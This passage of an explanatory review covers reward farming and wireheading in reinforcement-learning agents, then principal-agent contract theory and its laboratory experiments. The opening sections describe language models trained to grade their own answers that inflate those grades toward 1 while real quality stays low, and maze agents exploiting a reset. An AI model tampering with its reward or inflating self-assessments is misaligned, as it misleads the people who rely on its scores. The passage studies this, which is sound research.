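Five of the failed predictions concerned farming. The first was that it would appear in KeyCorridor and increase with the size of the reward for needs. A formula combining need growth, the discount factor and the size of the reward also failed to predict it. Metoyer expected that cutting the discount factor to 0.95 would leave at most 2 of 10 runs farming, but 7 still farmed. Another prediction was that agents farm because they haven't yet found the goal, but starting them in the goal room early in training made no difference. The fifth prediction, that agents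 rewarded only once for each event would not farm, failed because of a measurement error. The counting rule used in that round labelled all ten runs as farming because their episodes were so long.

The other four failed predictions were that needs would speed up learning by growing back, that normalisation would increase repeated pressing, that a cost of 0.1 would be too low, and that many agents would partly learn the task before losing it. The last failure changed the explanation of the collapse. Most agents had never learned the task, whereas Metoyer had thought they were drawn away from it after starting to learn it.

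The proof of the 0.75 limit, the comparison with solutions on 200 layouts and the replays of trained agents all came after the experiments. The proof holds for any sequence of events, so its timing doesn't weaken it. The comparison left more room for after-the-fact choices, since Metoyer added the route with a second key pick-up when simpler routes fell short. But one better route is enough to show that failing isn't optimal on a given layout.

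### When tampering is the best policy

The word wireheading comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. In most work on wireheading, tampering with the reward signal earns the most reward, so a perfect learner would do it. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer a question and then grade their own answer between 0 and 1. In one version, the grade was the reward, so the best policy was to give every answer a 1.

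On a news summarisation task, the 8-billion-parameter model's grades for its own summaries rose to about 0.95, while an outside measure of quality stayed near 0.05. When the model was trained on the outside measure, that measure reached about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since the models still overrated their summaries by 0.55 when their grades had no effect on the reward, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward.

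A better learning algorithm would make this problem worse because it would find the top grade sooner. Africa and Ting's remedy is to remove the grade from the reward. In Metoyer's mazes, a better algorithm could solve the task with the reward unchanged. Analyzing incentives correctly predicts the outcome for Africa and Ting's models but gives the wrong prediction for Metoyer's agents, because it describes the best policy, which PPO never came close to learning.

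Burda and colleagues ran an experiment closer to Metoyer's, in which a curiosity-driven agent could change the channel on a television. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents still found the goal. The curiosity reward had no cap, so the experiment does not show whether the agents were making a mistake or collecting a larger reward.

### How far the result reaches

Metoyer is the sole author of both papers, which use one learning algorithm on small grid mazes. *Satisfied, Not Solving* used the same PPO settings throughout, except for the normalisation and one run with a different discount factor. These settings include a small bonus for random behaviour. With most of the reward for needs already collected, this bonus may have helped to keep the policies close to random, but Metoyer didn't vary it.

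The software also had a flaw that made it miss door movements during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the maze, and pick-ups and door movements on the last step of every episode. The dates of the predictions in that paper come from Metoyer's own records. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* corrected the event detector and published its protocol before the search began, and the reset still stopped agents from learning DoorKey.

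A free reset that is always available is also an extreme case, since few real systems would offer one. Metoyer suggests that something similar might happen if developers trained a language model on its own assessments alongside a rare task reward, but did not test this. Checking the result with other algorithms and settings would take little compute, since all the training for *Satisfied, Not Solving* took about 16 hours on one Apple computer. The code is public.

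## Contracts that pay most for a middle outcome

Metoyer could charge the agents for each press of the reset because the software recorded it, but employers often see only results, which also depend on luck. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem* with hidden effort. The principal wants effort, the agent would rather avoid it, and pay can depend only on the outcome. The best contract for the principal sometimes pays most for a middle outcome. In laboratory experiments, however, many principals did not offer such a contract even when it would have earned them more, and agents often worked less under it than under ordinary pay.

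### Paying for evidence of effort

Suppose an outcome has probability p if the agent works and q if they don't. Promising 1 more unit of pay for that outcome makes working more attractive by p − q, and costs the principal p on average when the agent works. Each unit of expected pay therefore buys an incentive of

(p − q)/p = 1 − q/p.

The principal gets the most for the money by paying for outcomes with a high *likelihood ratio*, p/q, because these are the strongest evidence of effort. The ratio doesn't depend on how much the outcome is worth to the principal. A cautious agent dislikes having all their pay depend on one outcome, so the best contract for them spreads the pay more widely but still pays more where the ratio is higher.

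Pay can fall at the top when the highest outcomes are poor evidence of effort. Flannery and Roberts (2018), in *The Use of Non-monotonic Contracts in a Single Period Game*, trace the simplest case to Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*. If the highest outcomes are equally likely whatever the agent does, they carry no information about effort, and paying for them is a waste. For example, a firm may make record profits because a competitor went bankrupt. A very high profit can even be a bad sign. Flannery and Roberts retell the story of FedEx's founder, who kept the company going by winning $27,000 at blackjack in Las Vegas. Shareholders would not want to reward other executives for gambling like this.

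Holmström (1979) had already shown that information about the agent's action has value in a contract. Most analyses at the time looked for contracts under which a small change in effort would leave the agent no better or worse off. James Mirrlees showed that this method is generally invalid, because a level of effort that meets this condition may not be the agent's best choice. Grossman and Hart instead found, for each level of effort, the cheapest contract that would make the agent choose it. The principal can then pick the most profitable level.

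### When better outcomes are better evidence

In many jobs, a better result is stronger evidence of effort. Economists call this the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. For any two levels of effort, the probability of an outcome under higher effort, divided by its probability under lower effort, never falls as the outcome improves. With only two levels of effort, this property makes the best contract monotone, because the formula above never sets higher pay for a worse outcome.

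With three levels it may not be enough, because the contract may also have to stop the agent from working harder than the principal wants. Here is an invented example that has the property:

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Poor result | Fair result | Excellent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Moderate | 3 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Heavy | 4 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Suppose the principal wants moderate effort. An idle agent can't produce an excellent result, so the cheapest way to rule out idleness is to pay 30 for an excellent result and nothing otherwise. But the agent would then choose heavy effort, which is worth 0.4 × 30 − 4 = 8 to it, over moderate effort, which is worth nothing. If pay can't be negative, the cheapest contract that supports moderate effort pays 0 for a poor result, 8 for a fair one and 6 for an excellent one. The agent then expects 1.6 from each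 level of effort, so it has no reason to depart from the moderate one.

Pay falls at the top here, but no sensible principal would use this contract to get moderate effort. If the agent worked heavily under the same contract, expected pay would rise by only 1, from 4.6 to 5.6. Moving from moderate to heavy effort adds at least half as much revenue as moving from none to moderate. So if moderate effort is worth its 4.6 in pay, heavy effort adds at least 2.3 in revenue, more than the extra pay. This fits Monahan and Vemuri's argument in *Monotonicity of Second-Best Optimal Contracts* that, with three outcomes, the property does make the principal's best contract monotone. They also argue that the example that led Grossman and Hart to require stronger conditions contains an error.

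### A top outcome that depends only on luck

Flannery and Roberts designed a game in which the property fails. The principal receives revenue of 12, 36 or 48 units. The agent starts with 20 units and can spend 12 of them on high effort.

| Effort | Revenue 12 | Revenue 36 | Revenue 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (costs 0) | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| High (costs 12) | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The middle outcome proves that the agent worked, and the top outcome reveals nothing. Let the contract pay x, y and z for the three outcomes. High effort is worthwhile for an agent who cares only about average earnings if

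¾y + ¼z − 12 ≥ ¾x + ¼z.

The top payment z appears on both sides and cancels, leaving y − x ≥ 16. Since payments can't be negative, the cheapest contract that satisfies this is (0, 16, 0). It leaves the agent indifferent between working and not working, so assume for now that they work. The principal then expects ¾ × (36 − 16) + ¼ × 48 = 27. If the principal pays nothing, the agent doesn't work and the principal expects ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 48 = 21. In a monotone contract, the top payment must also be at least 16, so the principal expects at most 23.

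A principal might worry that (0, 16, 0) is too risky for the agent, who ends up with only 8 units if they work and the top outcome occurs. It also gives the agent less than the principal. Flannery and Roberts chose their numbers so that other peaked contracts answer both concerns:

| Contract | Principal expects | Agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), low effort | 21 | 20 |
| (0, 16, 0), high effort | 27 | 20 |
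| (0, 16, 12), high effort | 24 | 23 |
| (0, 16, 14), high effort | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| (0, 16, 16), high effort | 23 | 24 |

With (0, 16, 12), an agent who works never ends up with less than the 20 units they started with. With (0, 16, 14), the two players have the same expected payoff. Pay has to rise with the outcome only if the goal is for both players to end up with equal amounts in every outcome. The contract (0, 14, 20) gives each player 22 units after the middle outcome and 28 after the top one, but the agent would earn 1.5 units more on average by not working.

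The contract (0, 16, 0) is also a safe offer, because an agent who ignores it receives nothing and the principal still expects 21. Paying nothing is better only if the agent would have worked for free.

### What the principals offered

Students at the University of Arizona played the game for three practice rounds and five paid ones, with 10 units worth a dollar. In one group, 25 principals faced 25 human agents, and the software formed new pairs each round. In the other, 40 principals faced a computer agent that always took the action with the higher expected payoff and worked if the two were tied. The instructions for these principals included this rule. A program drew the outcomes in both groups, so no agent could hide or hold back a good result.

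| Contracts offered in paid rounds | Human agents | Computer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 15.3% | 32.5% |
| Rising | 57.3% | 46.0% |
| Flat | 23.4% | 15.5% |
| Other | 4.0% | 6.0% |

Principals had no need to be fair to a computer program, and they could tell from its rule how it would respond. Yet two-thirds of the contracts they offered it were not peaked, which suggests that many principals didn't see what the best contract looked like. Some were learning, since the share of peaked contracts rose to 35.8 per cent in the last three rounds. With human agents, that share stayed at about 15 per cent.

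The principals' earnings also suggest that they were confused. They earned about 87 units over the five paid rounds with human agents and 82 with the computer, a difference that was not statistically significant. A principal who paid nothing in every round would have earned 105 on average, even if no agent ever worked. Many principals paid agents for the top outcome, where the payment could not affect effort.

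The gap between the two groups must have another source. When Flannery and Roberts asked principals how they would treat the other type of agent, about 57 per cent said they would offer different contracts. Several doubted that people would work out the averages as a computer does, and a few mentioned fairness, including one who wrote, "I would like to be more fair with a person." None seemed concerned about the agent's attitude to risk. Flannery and Roberts call a contract "fair" if it covers the cost of effort and doesn't pay less for the top outcome, but leaves the agent slightly better off not working. Such contracts made up 19.2 per cent of those offered to human agents and 6.5 per cent of those offered to the computer.

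### How people and the computer responded

The computer agent compares two averages. It exerts effort if the middle payment exceeds the bottom one by at least 16, and otherwise does nothing. The top payment does not affect its choice. The program was given the probabilities and the rule for choosing, so unlike Metoyer's trained agents, it was guaranteed to find the better action.

People were less predictable, taking the better-paying action in 66 per cent of cases. They chose high effort 40 per cent of the time, although only 13.6 per cent of their contracts made it worthwhile. The computer chose high effort 38.5 per cent of the time, exactly as often as its contracts made it worthwhile. The two groups therefore produced about the same amount of effort, but people often did so under contracts that didn't make it worthwhile.

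Of the 125 contracts offered to people, 17 made effort worthwhile, and agents worked under 12 of those. They also worked under 38 of the other 108. Of these 38 contracts, 14 were "fair" in the sense above, 13 covered or nearly covered the cost of effort, and 7 were very generous. Three paid almost nothing in any outcome.

Many of these agents gave up very little. Under (0, 12, 12), an agent who works loses 3 units on average, or 30 cents, and raises the principal's expected earnings from 18 to 27. An agent might accept that loss out of kindness, or might see that the contract covered the cost of 12 and not calculate further. We can't tell which from the choices alone. Either way, the choices explain why principals with human agents had less reason to look for a peaked contract, since (0, 12, 12) would earn the principal as much as (0, 16, 0) if every agent worked under it.

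The experiment offers almost no evidence on how people respond to a well-designed peaked contract. Agents received only five peaked contracts that would have earned the principal more than paying nothing, and these probably all came from the same person. Agents did not work under three of them: (0, 16, 0), (0, 16, 8) and (0, 16, 12). All three give the agent the same average earnings for working as for not working, although Flannery and Roberts count them as cases where the agent turned down higher expected earnings. Under the first, not working gives a certain 20 units, while working gives 24 or 8, so a cautious agent has good reason not to work. Only the refusal to work under (0, 16, 12) is hard to explain by caution, because working was the less risky choice.

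### The same average incentive in two shapes

Flannery and Roberts ran a second experiment to isolate the effect of the contract's shape. They published it in a journal in 2021 and give the details in a 2019 manuscript, *The Effect of Contract Structure and Intentions on Agent Effort*. The game had the same revenues, costs and probabilities, but principals now ranked five fixed contracts, and a higher rank made a contract more likely to apply. Agents chose an effort level for each contract before learning which one applied. The agent saw the rankings in 38 pairs but not in the other 31.

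The main comparison is between the monotone contract (0, 16, 20) and the peaked contract (2, 18, 14). Both give the agent an average of 25 units with or without effort, and both give the principal 22 if the agent works.

| Contract | Average cost of working to the agent | High effort, rankings hidden | High effort, rankings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 16, 20) | 0 | 77% | 76% |
| (2, 18, 14) | 0 | 63% | 70% |
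| (6, 14, 22) | 6 | 35% | 31% |
| (12, 12, 12) | 12 | 11% | 13% |
| (0, 0, 0) | 12 | 10% | 8% |

With hidden rankings, agents put in more effort under the monotone contract in all eight paid rounds, though the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level in only two. Flannery and Roberts conclude that agents prefer monotone contracts. They suggest that a peaked contract may seem unfair because the agent's pay falls as the principal's revenue rises.

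Risk aversion is another possible explanation, because the incentives are equal only on average. Under the monotone contract, an agent gets 20 or 40 units without working and 24 or 28 with work. Under the peaked contract, the amounts are 22 or 34 without work and 26 or 22 with it. Working narrows the spread from 20 units to 4 under the monotone contract, but only from 12 to 4 under the peaked one, so a risk-averse agent has a stronger reason to work under the monotone contract. Working and not working also had the same average value, so even a slight preference can determine an agent's choice. The gap might shrink if working paid clearly more on average.

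One result does favour the fairness explanation. When agents could see the rankings, they worked under the peaked contract 60 per cent of the time if the principal had ranked it first and 79 per cent of the time if the principal had ranked it fourth. Its payments were the same in both cases, so risk can't explain the difference. However, the trend was only weakly significant, and the different rankings came from different principals.

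The other three contracts test whether agents care about the total earnings of both players. High effort adds 18 units to expected revenue and costs 12, so it raises the expected total by 6. Agents who cared only about the total would work under every contract, but few worked under (12, 12, 12), even though it covers the cost of effort. Flannery and Roberts interpret the higher rate under (6, 14, 22) as a return for generosity. But this contract also halves the average net cost of working, from 12 to 6. The rates in the table follow that cost closely, so some agents may have been willing to help the principal when it was cheap. That would also explain why so many agents in the first experiment worked under contracts that fell only slightly short.

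At the observed rates, the principal would have earned most from the contract that paid nothing. With hidden rankings, the principal would have averaged 22.8 units under that contract, compared with 20.6 under the monotone contract and 19.8 under the peaked one. The monotone and peaked contracts each paid the agent 5 units more than the minimum needed. The cheaper contract (0, 16, 0) was not on the list, but it would have earned the principal more than paying nothing if more than 30 per cent of agents had worked under it.

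Principals judged the contracts poorly, though they had all played both roles in practice rounds. When agents could see the rankings, principals gave the generous contract (6, 14, 22) the best average rank, apparently because they expected gratitude, but agents did not show it. When the rankings were hidden, the peaked contract had the best average rank. The hidden rankings were noisy, especially in the early rounds, but they suggest that principals had little objection to peaked pay when they did not have to write the contract themselves.

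### Paying most for a failure followed by a success

Other experiments used a two-period game in which the best contract has an unusual shape for a different reason. The agent can work in each period, and work in the first also improves the chances in the second. A poor first result makes later success less likely, so it takes a larger prize to keep the agent trying. Brosig and Lukas (2006), in *Experimental evidence on the appropriateness of non-monotone incentive contracts*, let principals choose between two contracts, with these payments in euros before the cost of effort, which was 0.45 per period:

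| First and second result | Non-monotone contract | Monotone contract |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| High, low | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Low, high | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| High, high | 3.00 | 3.40 |

If agents maximise their income, the principal expects 1.56 euros per round from the non-monotone contract and 1.35 from the monotone one. Brosig and Lukas report an earlier experiment with the same kind of choice, in which 15 of 18 principals picked the non-monotone contract. Lukas also found in *Get More for Less?* that such contracts, though possibly unfair, could have the desired effect on effort.

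Principals' preference for the non-monotone contract nearly disappeared when agents knew more. When the instructions told agents that their contract was non-monotone, 11 of 19 principals chose it. When agents saw both contracts, 9 of 19 did. A third version formed new pairs each round and let agents refuse, and principals chose the non-monotone contract in 114 of 200 cases. They may have expected agents to resent a contract labelled non-monotone, but agents refused only one of the 114 offers.

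Brosig and Lukas write in their abstract that agents then supplied the effort principals wanted, but their tables give this weaker support. In the three versions, agents made the income-maximising choices in both periods in 27, 28 and 49 per cent of rounds under the non-monotone contract, and in 48, 69 and 71 per cent under the monotone one. The difference came mainly in the second period, perhaps because maximising income under the non-monotone contract means taking a risk after a poor start. An agent who worked in the first period and got a low result can raise their average income from 1.58 to 1.68 euros by working again, but then has a one-in-three chance of ending the round with nothing.

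The contracts also differ in generosity, as Flannery and Roberts point out. An income-maximising agent expects 2.00 euros from the monotone contract and 1.78 from the other, so agents may have been reciprocating the more generous offer rather than responding to the contract's shape.

*The monotonicity puzzle* (Brosig, Lukas and Riechmann, 2010), a later version of the study, again found that agents made better decisions under the monotone contract. The puzzle is that principals did not reliably choose the non-monotone contract, even though it was more profitable for them because its lower pay outweighed the lost effort. *Monotone vs. non-monotone incentive structures* (Lukas, 2018) also found that agents worked more under the monotone contract, and that telling them effort was in their own interest helped only under that contract. Again, the principals who always chose the non-monotone contract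 earned the most.

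## Repayments that fall as profits rise, and false reports

The peaked contracts in the last section paid the agent less for the top result than for a middle one. When an investor funds an entrepreneur, it can help to pay the investor less for the top result instead, because the entrepreneur then keeps more of it and has a stronger reason to aim for it. In a laboratory experiment, people with such a contract worked about as hard as theory predicts. But the contract also gives both sides a reason to falsify the result, and when entrepreneurs could do so, their false reports eventually eliminated the investor's profit.

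### Whose payoff falls

In *Limited Liability and Incentive Contracting with Ex Ante Action Choices*, Innes (1990) analysed an entrepreneur who needs outside money for a project. Harder work makes high revenue more likely, but the investor can't observe the work. The entrepreneur has *limited liability*, meaning they never repay more than the project earns.

Reiß and Wolff (2014), in *Incentive effects of funding contracts*, built a small version of this model for an experiment. A project costs 3,120 units to start, and the investor requires an average repayment of 3,900, a return of 25 per cent. The entrepreneur chooses an effort x between 0 and 100, which costs them x²/2. Two of the contracts were:

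| Revenue | Probability | Repayment under debt | Falling repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6 − 0.006x | 500 | 500 |
| 9,000 | 0.4 | 7,383 | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.006x | 7,383 | 500 |

Under debt, the entrepreneur owes a fixed 7,383, or all of the project's revenue if that is less. Under the other contract, the investor's payoff is non-monotone in revenue, rising from 500 to 9,000 and then dropping back to 500. The entrepreneur's payoff is still monotone, because they keep nothing from the two lower revenues and 9,500 from the highest.

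### Why debt weakens effort

One more unit of effort moves 0.6 percentage points of probability from the lowest revenue to the highest, which adds 0.006 × 9,500 = 57 to expected revenue. At effort x, that extra unit costs the entrepreneur about x. An entrepreneur who kept all the revenue would therefore choose an effort of 57, which also maximizes the two sides' combined payoff.

With an investor, the entrepreneur also has to subtract the *marginal expected repayment*, the amount by which one more unit of effort raises the average repayment:

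MR = Σ pᵢ′(x) · tᵢ.

Here tᵢ is the repayment at revenue level i, and pᵢ′(x) is the change in that level's probability per unit of effort. In Reiß and Wolff's version, MR is 0.006 × (t₃ − t₁), and the entrepreneur's best effort is 57 − MR.

If the repayment were the same at every revenue, MR would be zero, because the changes in probability add up to zero. But a fixed repayment could be at most 500, because the project sometimes earns only that much, and 500 is far too little for the investor. Under debt, the investor gets 500 from a failed project and 7,383 from a successful one, so MR is 0.006 × 6,883 = 41.3. Of the 57 units that extra effort adds, the investor receives 41.3 and the entrepreneur only 15.7, so the entrepreneur chooses an effort of 15.7. Debt weakens effort whenever the project may earn less than the entrepreneur owes, because effort then makes full repayment more likely,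 which benefits the investor.

With the falling repayment, the investor receives 500 at both the lowest and the highest revenue. MR is then zero, and effort returns to 57. The investor recovers the money from the middle revenue, whose probability doesn't depend on effort. As with peaked pay, the principle is to reward outcomes that are evidence of effort, but here the best evidence is the highest revenue. If the investor took nothing at the highest revenue, the entrepreneur would choose an effort of 60, and the last three units of effort would cost more than they added.

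A repayment that falls as profits rise increases the total gain from the project by 55 per cent compared with debt, from 1,552 to 2,405 units. The investor still expects a profit of 780, while the entrepreneur's share rises from 770 to 1,625.

### Sabotage and borrowed profits

Innes also gave a practical objection, which is that such contracts can reward the investor for reducing revenue. Suppose the project is about to earn 10,000, of which the investor would receive 500. If the investor spoils a sale worth 1,000, revenue drops to 9,000 and the investor receives all of it. An entrepreneur who expects this has no reason to work, because they would keep nothing at any revenue.

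The entrepreneur can also cheat by overstating revenue. If the project earns 9,000, they owe all of it. But if they secretly borrow 1,000 from a friend and add it to the accounts, revenue appears to be 10,000 and they owe only 500. After repaying the friend, they keep 8,500. This is a human form of reward tampering, like the reset in Metoyer's mazes.

Dewatripont, Legros and Matthews (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Capital Structure Dynamics*, use these two kinds of cheating to justify a common restriction in this field, that the investor's payoff must never fall as revenue rises. Either kind turns a falling repayment into one that doesn't fall. If inflating revenue is free, the entrepreneur reports whichever revenue at or above the true one has the lowest repayment. As true revenue rises, fewer reports remain to choose from, so the lowest repayment can't fall. In the example it is 500 at every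 revenue, and the investor loses an average of 2,620 per project. If sabotage is free, the investor picks the highest repayment among all revenues at or below the true one, which can't fall either.

Innes showed that under this restriction, debt is the best contract if both sides care only about their average payoffs. Reiß and Wolff's numbers show why. A debt of 6,449 and an 80 per cent share of revenue both bring the investor about 3,640 on average, but the entrepreneur does best by choosing an effort of 21.3 under the debt and 11.4 under the share. A cautious entrepreneur may still dislike debt, because it leaves them with nothing after a poor result.

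Dewatripont and colleagues add that an entrepreneur may also be able to destroy output. In that case the entrepreneur's own payoff must not fall as revenue rises either, because an agent who earned most for a middle result would throw away part of a better one. This would rule out the peaked pay described in the last section.

The argument about borrowing assumes that the friend can lend enough. Koufopoulos, Kozhan and Trigilia (2019), in *Optimal Security Design under Asymmetric Information and Profit Manipulation*, consider a limit on this. In their example, a project earns $10, $20 or $30, and the entrepreneur can add at most $15 to the accounts. Someone who earned $10 can claim $20 but not $30, and someone who earned $20 can claim $30.

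Suppose the contract asks for $10, $20 and $5 when profits are $10, $20 and $30. An entrepreneur who earned $20 claims $30 and pays $5, but one who earned $10 can't claim $30 and pays $10. The investor receives $10, $5 and $5, so the repayment falls as profits rise even with false reports. An investor who foresees these reports can adjust the terms.

In Koufopoulos and colleagues' model, the entrepreneur has private information about the project's quality rather than their effort, though the researchers say similar insights extend to Innes's model. They find that the best contract is often non-monotone and leads to false reports that the investor expects. Debt is optimal only if the entrepreneur can inflate revenue far enough, and even then some non-monotone contract does equally well. They concede such contracts are hard to find in practice, but give managers' bonuses as an example. If a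 company pays a large bonus for reaching a profit target, its investors get less just above the target than just below it, and its managers have a reason to inflate a result that falls slightly short.

### Effort approached the prediction with practice

Reiß and Wolff recruited 191 people in Erfurt, Konstanz and Maastricht. Each played the entrepreneur under a single contract, almost all for 15 rounds. The investor was a computer program, so kindness towards another person was unlikely to affect participants' choices. In each round, participants chose an effort level and received the average payoff from 50 projects run at that level, which removed most of the risk.

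Four groups of about 24 people had these contracts:

| Contract | Predicted effort | Average effort observed |
|---|---|---|
| No repayment | 57.0 | Near 57 throughout |
| Falling repayment | 57.0 | Near 57 throughout |
| Debt of 7,383 | 15.7 | 66.2 in the first round, then down towards the prediction |
| 72.5% share of revenue | 15.7 | Too high at first, then close to the prediction |

With the debt contract, an entrepreneur who chose an effort of 66 lost about 500 units per project on average, because the investor took most of what the effort earned. People gradually worked less. From the eighth round on, their effort no longer differed significantly from the predicted 15.7 in one statistical test, though the average stayed somewhat higher.

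Perhaps these people understood the contract but were trying out different levels while mistakes were cheap. To check this, Reiß and Wolff had another 24 people make the debt decision only once, with 15 times as much money at stake. Their average effort was 65.1, almost the same as in the first round of the longer game. Higher stakes evidently didn't help people work out the incentive in advance. (The two groups did play in different cities.)

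Reiß and Wolff's tests only partly support their conclusion that the contracts made no difference in the early rounds. People with the 72.5 per cent share worked significantly less than those with the falling repayment in every round, including the first, perhaps because it is easier to see that a fixed share takes most of any gain. Effort also differed significantly between debt and the falling repayment in at least 13 of the 15 rounds, so the period without a difference was short.

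People started with high effort under the falling repayment, which is weak evidence that they understood it. People with debt also started with high effort, and the falling repayment happened to reward it.

The last seven rounds are more convincing. In them, each additional unit of marginal expected repayment went with 0.94 units less effort, close to the predicted 1, although this estimate rests on only four contracts. Entrepreneurs with the falling repayment earned 150 per cent more than those with debt. Reiß and Wolff estimate that switching from debt to the falling repayment would have raised the total gain in these rounds by about 26 per cent. This is less than the predicted 55 per cent, partly because people with debt still worked harder than predicted.

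Debt's predicted advantage over a revenue share was harder to detect. When the two contracts had the same expected repayment of about 3,640, people worked significantly more under debt only in the last four rounds.

### False reports grew with practice too

Another group of 24 had the falling repayment but reported some of the results themselves. The software showed the investor when revenue was 500. When revenue was higher, the entrepreneur reported either 9,000 or 10,000, with no check and no penalty. Reporting 10,000 after earning 9,000 saved the entrepreneur 8,500 units.

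Nobody did this in the first round. False reports became more common over time but stayed well below the maximum. Effort remained near 57, as the theory predicts even for someone who always lies. That person repays 500 whatever the revenue, so their marginal expected repayment is still zero. The lies therefore moved money from the investor to the entrepreneur without reducing the total.

The investor could not afford many lies. If entrepreneurs misreport a fraction f of the middle results, then

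investor's average profit = 780 − 3,400 · f,

where 3,400 is the 8,500 units lost per lie times the 0.4 chance of a middle result. The profit reaches zero when f is 23 per cent. In the experiment it dropped slightly below zero in rounds 11 and 13, which suggests that people were then misreporting roughly a quarter of the middle results. An investor who insisted on the full 25 per cent return would have turned down the contract long before that.

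Reiß and Wolff suggest that people didn't lie more because they may have needed time to discover the advantage, since the instructions described the opportunity cautiously. A reviewer of the paper thought the wording may have discouraged lying by telling people they had to report what the project earned. If so, the experiment understates the problem. But no human investor lost money and nobody risked punishment, which probably made lying easier than in a real business.

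Because a program played the investor, the experiment could not test sabotage. Reiß and Wolff still see a use for falling repayments where investors can verify results cheaply. One example is a loan under which the investor pays the entrepreneur a bonus for a high return.

### A learner that works on after its pay stops

Reiß and Wolff kept each person's contract the same in every round. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, ask what a principal can gain by changing the contract when the agent learns from past payoffs. Their main results concern a *mean-based* learner, which totals what each action would have earned in all the rounds so far and rarely chooses an action whose total is well below the best. Several standard learning algorithms are mean-based.

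In their example, a success is worth 1 to the principal and a failure 0. The agent has three options:

- no work, which costs nothing and never succeeds;
- moderate work, which costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time;
- full work, which costs 1/2 and always succeeds.

The principal pays a fixed amount for each success. A payment of 1/3 is just enough to induce moderate work, and 2/3 is just enough to induce full work. With either payment, the principal keeps an average of 1/3 per round, since ½ × (1 − 1/3) and 1 × (1 − 2/3) both equal 1/3. No other fixed payment does better, so the principal can earn at most 33.3 on average over 100 rounds.

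Now suppose the principal pays very slightly more than 2/3 for the first 50 rounds and nothing for the last 50. In the first half, full work has the best total by a small margin, so the agent works fully. Once the pay stops, each further round subtracts 1/2 from the total for full work and 1/6 from the total for moderate work:

| After round | Total for no work | Total for moderate work | Total for full work |
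|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 60 | 0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 80 | 0 | 3.3 | −6.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −16.7 |

The agent soon drops to moderate work. It then continues for almost 50 rounds without pay, because moderate work still has the highest total from when it was well paid. The principal earns 50 × 1/3 = 16.7 in the first half and 50 × 1/2 = 25 in the second, or 41.7 overall, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract.

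The mean-based learner responds to the average of all the contracts so far, so it keeps working past round 51, when an agent that responded only to the current contract would stop. The average payment for a success falls from 2/3 to 0.56 by round 60, and it reaches 1/3, the lowest average at which the learner will still do moderate work, only at round 100.

The agent gains 8.3 in the first half and loses it in the second. Its behaviour still meets a standard test of good learning called *no regret*, which compares the agent's earnings with those from the best single action repeated in every round. Never working would have earned 0, as would constant moderate work, so the agent, which also ends with 0, did no worse.

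To pass a stricter test, *no swap regret*, an agent must also have had nothing to gain by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used that action. Here, the agent would have saved the 8.3 by replacing moderate work with no work. Guruganesh and colleagues note that a principal can't do better than the best fixed contract against an agent that passes this test.

They prove that when a task can only succeed or fail, the principal's best plan against a mean-based learner always has this form, which they call a *free-fall contract*. The principal offers the same payment throughout a certain share of the rounds and nothing afterwards. In some settings the agent, as well as the principal, earns more than under the best fixed contract, because the high early pay more than makes up for the agent's later unpaid work.

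The plan depends on the principal knowing when the relationship will end. If the example ran for 200 rounds and the principal still stopped paying after 50, the agent would stop working at about round 100. The principal would end with 41.7, compared with 66.7 from a fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the possible advantage shrinks as the principal becomes less certain of the number of rounds.

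A mean-based learner would also be slow to respond if an investor replaced debt with a falling repayment. In Reiß and Wolff's model, its effort would be 57 minus the average marginal expected repayment over all past rounds. After 15 rounds of debt and 15 of the falling repayment, that average is 20.7, so the learner would choose an effort of about 36. An agent that considered only the new contract would choose 57 immediately. Nobody in Reiß and Wolff's experiment changed contracts, so it can't show whether people keep responding to old incentives in this way.
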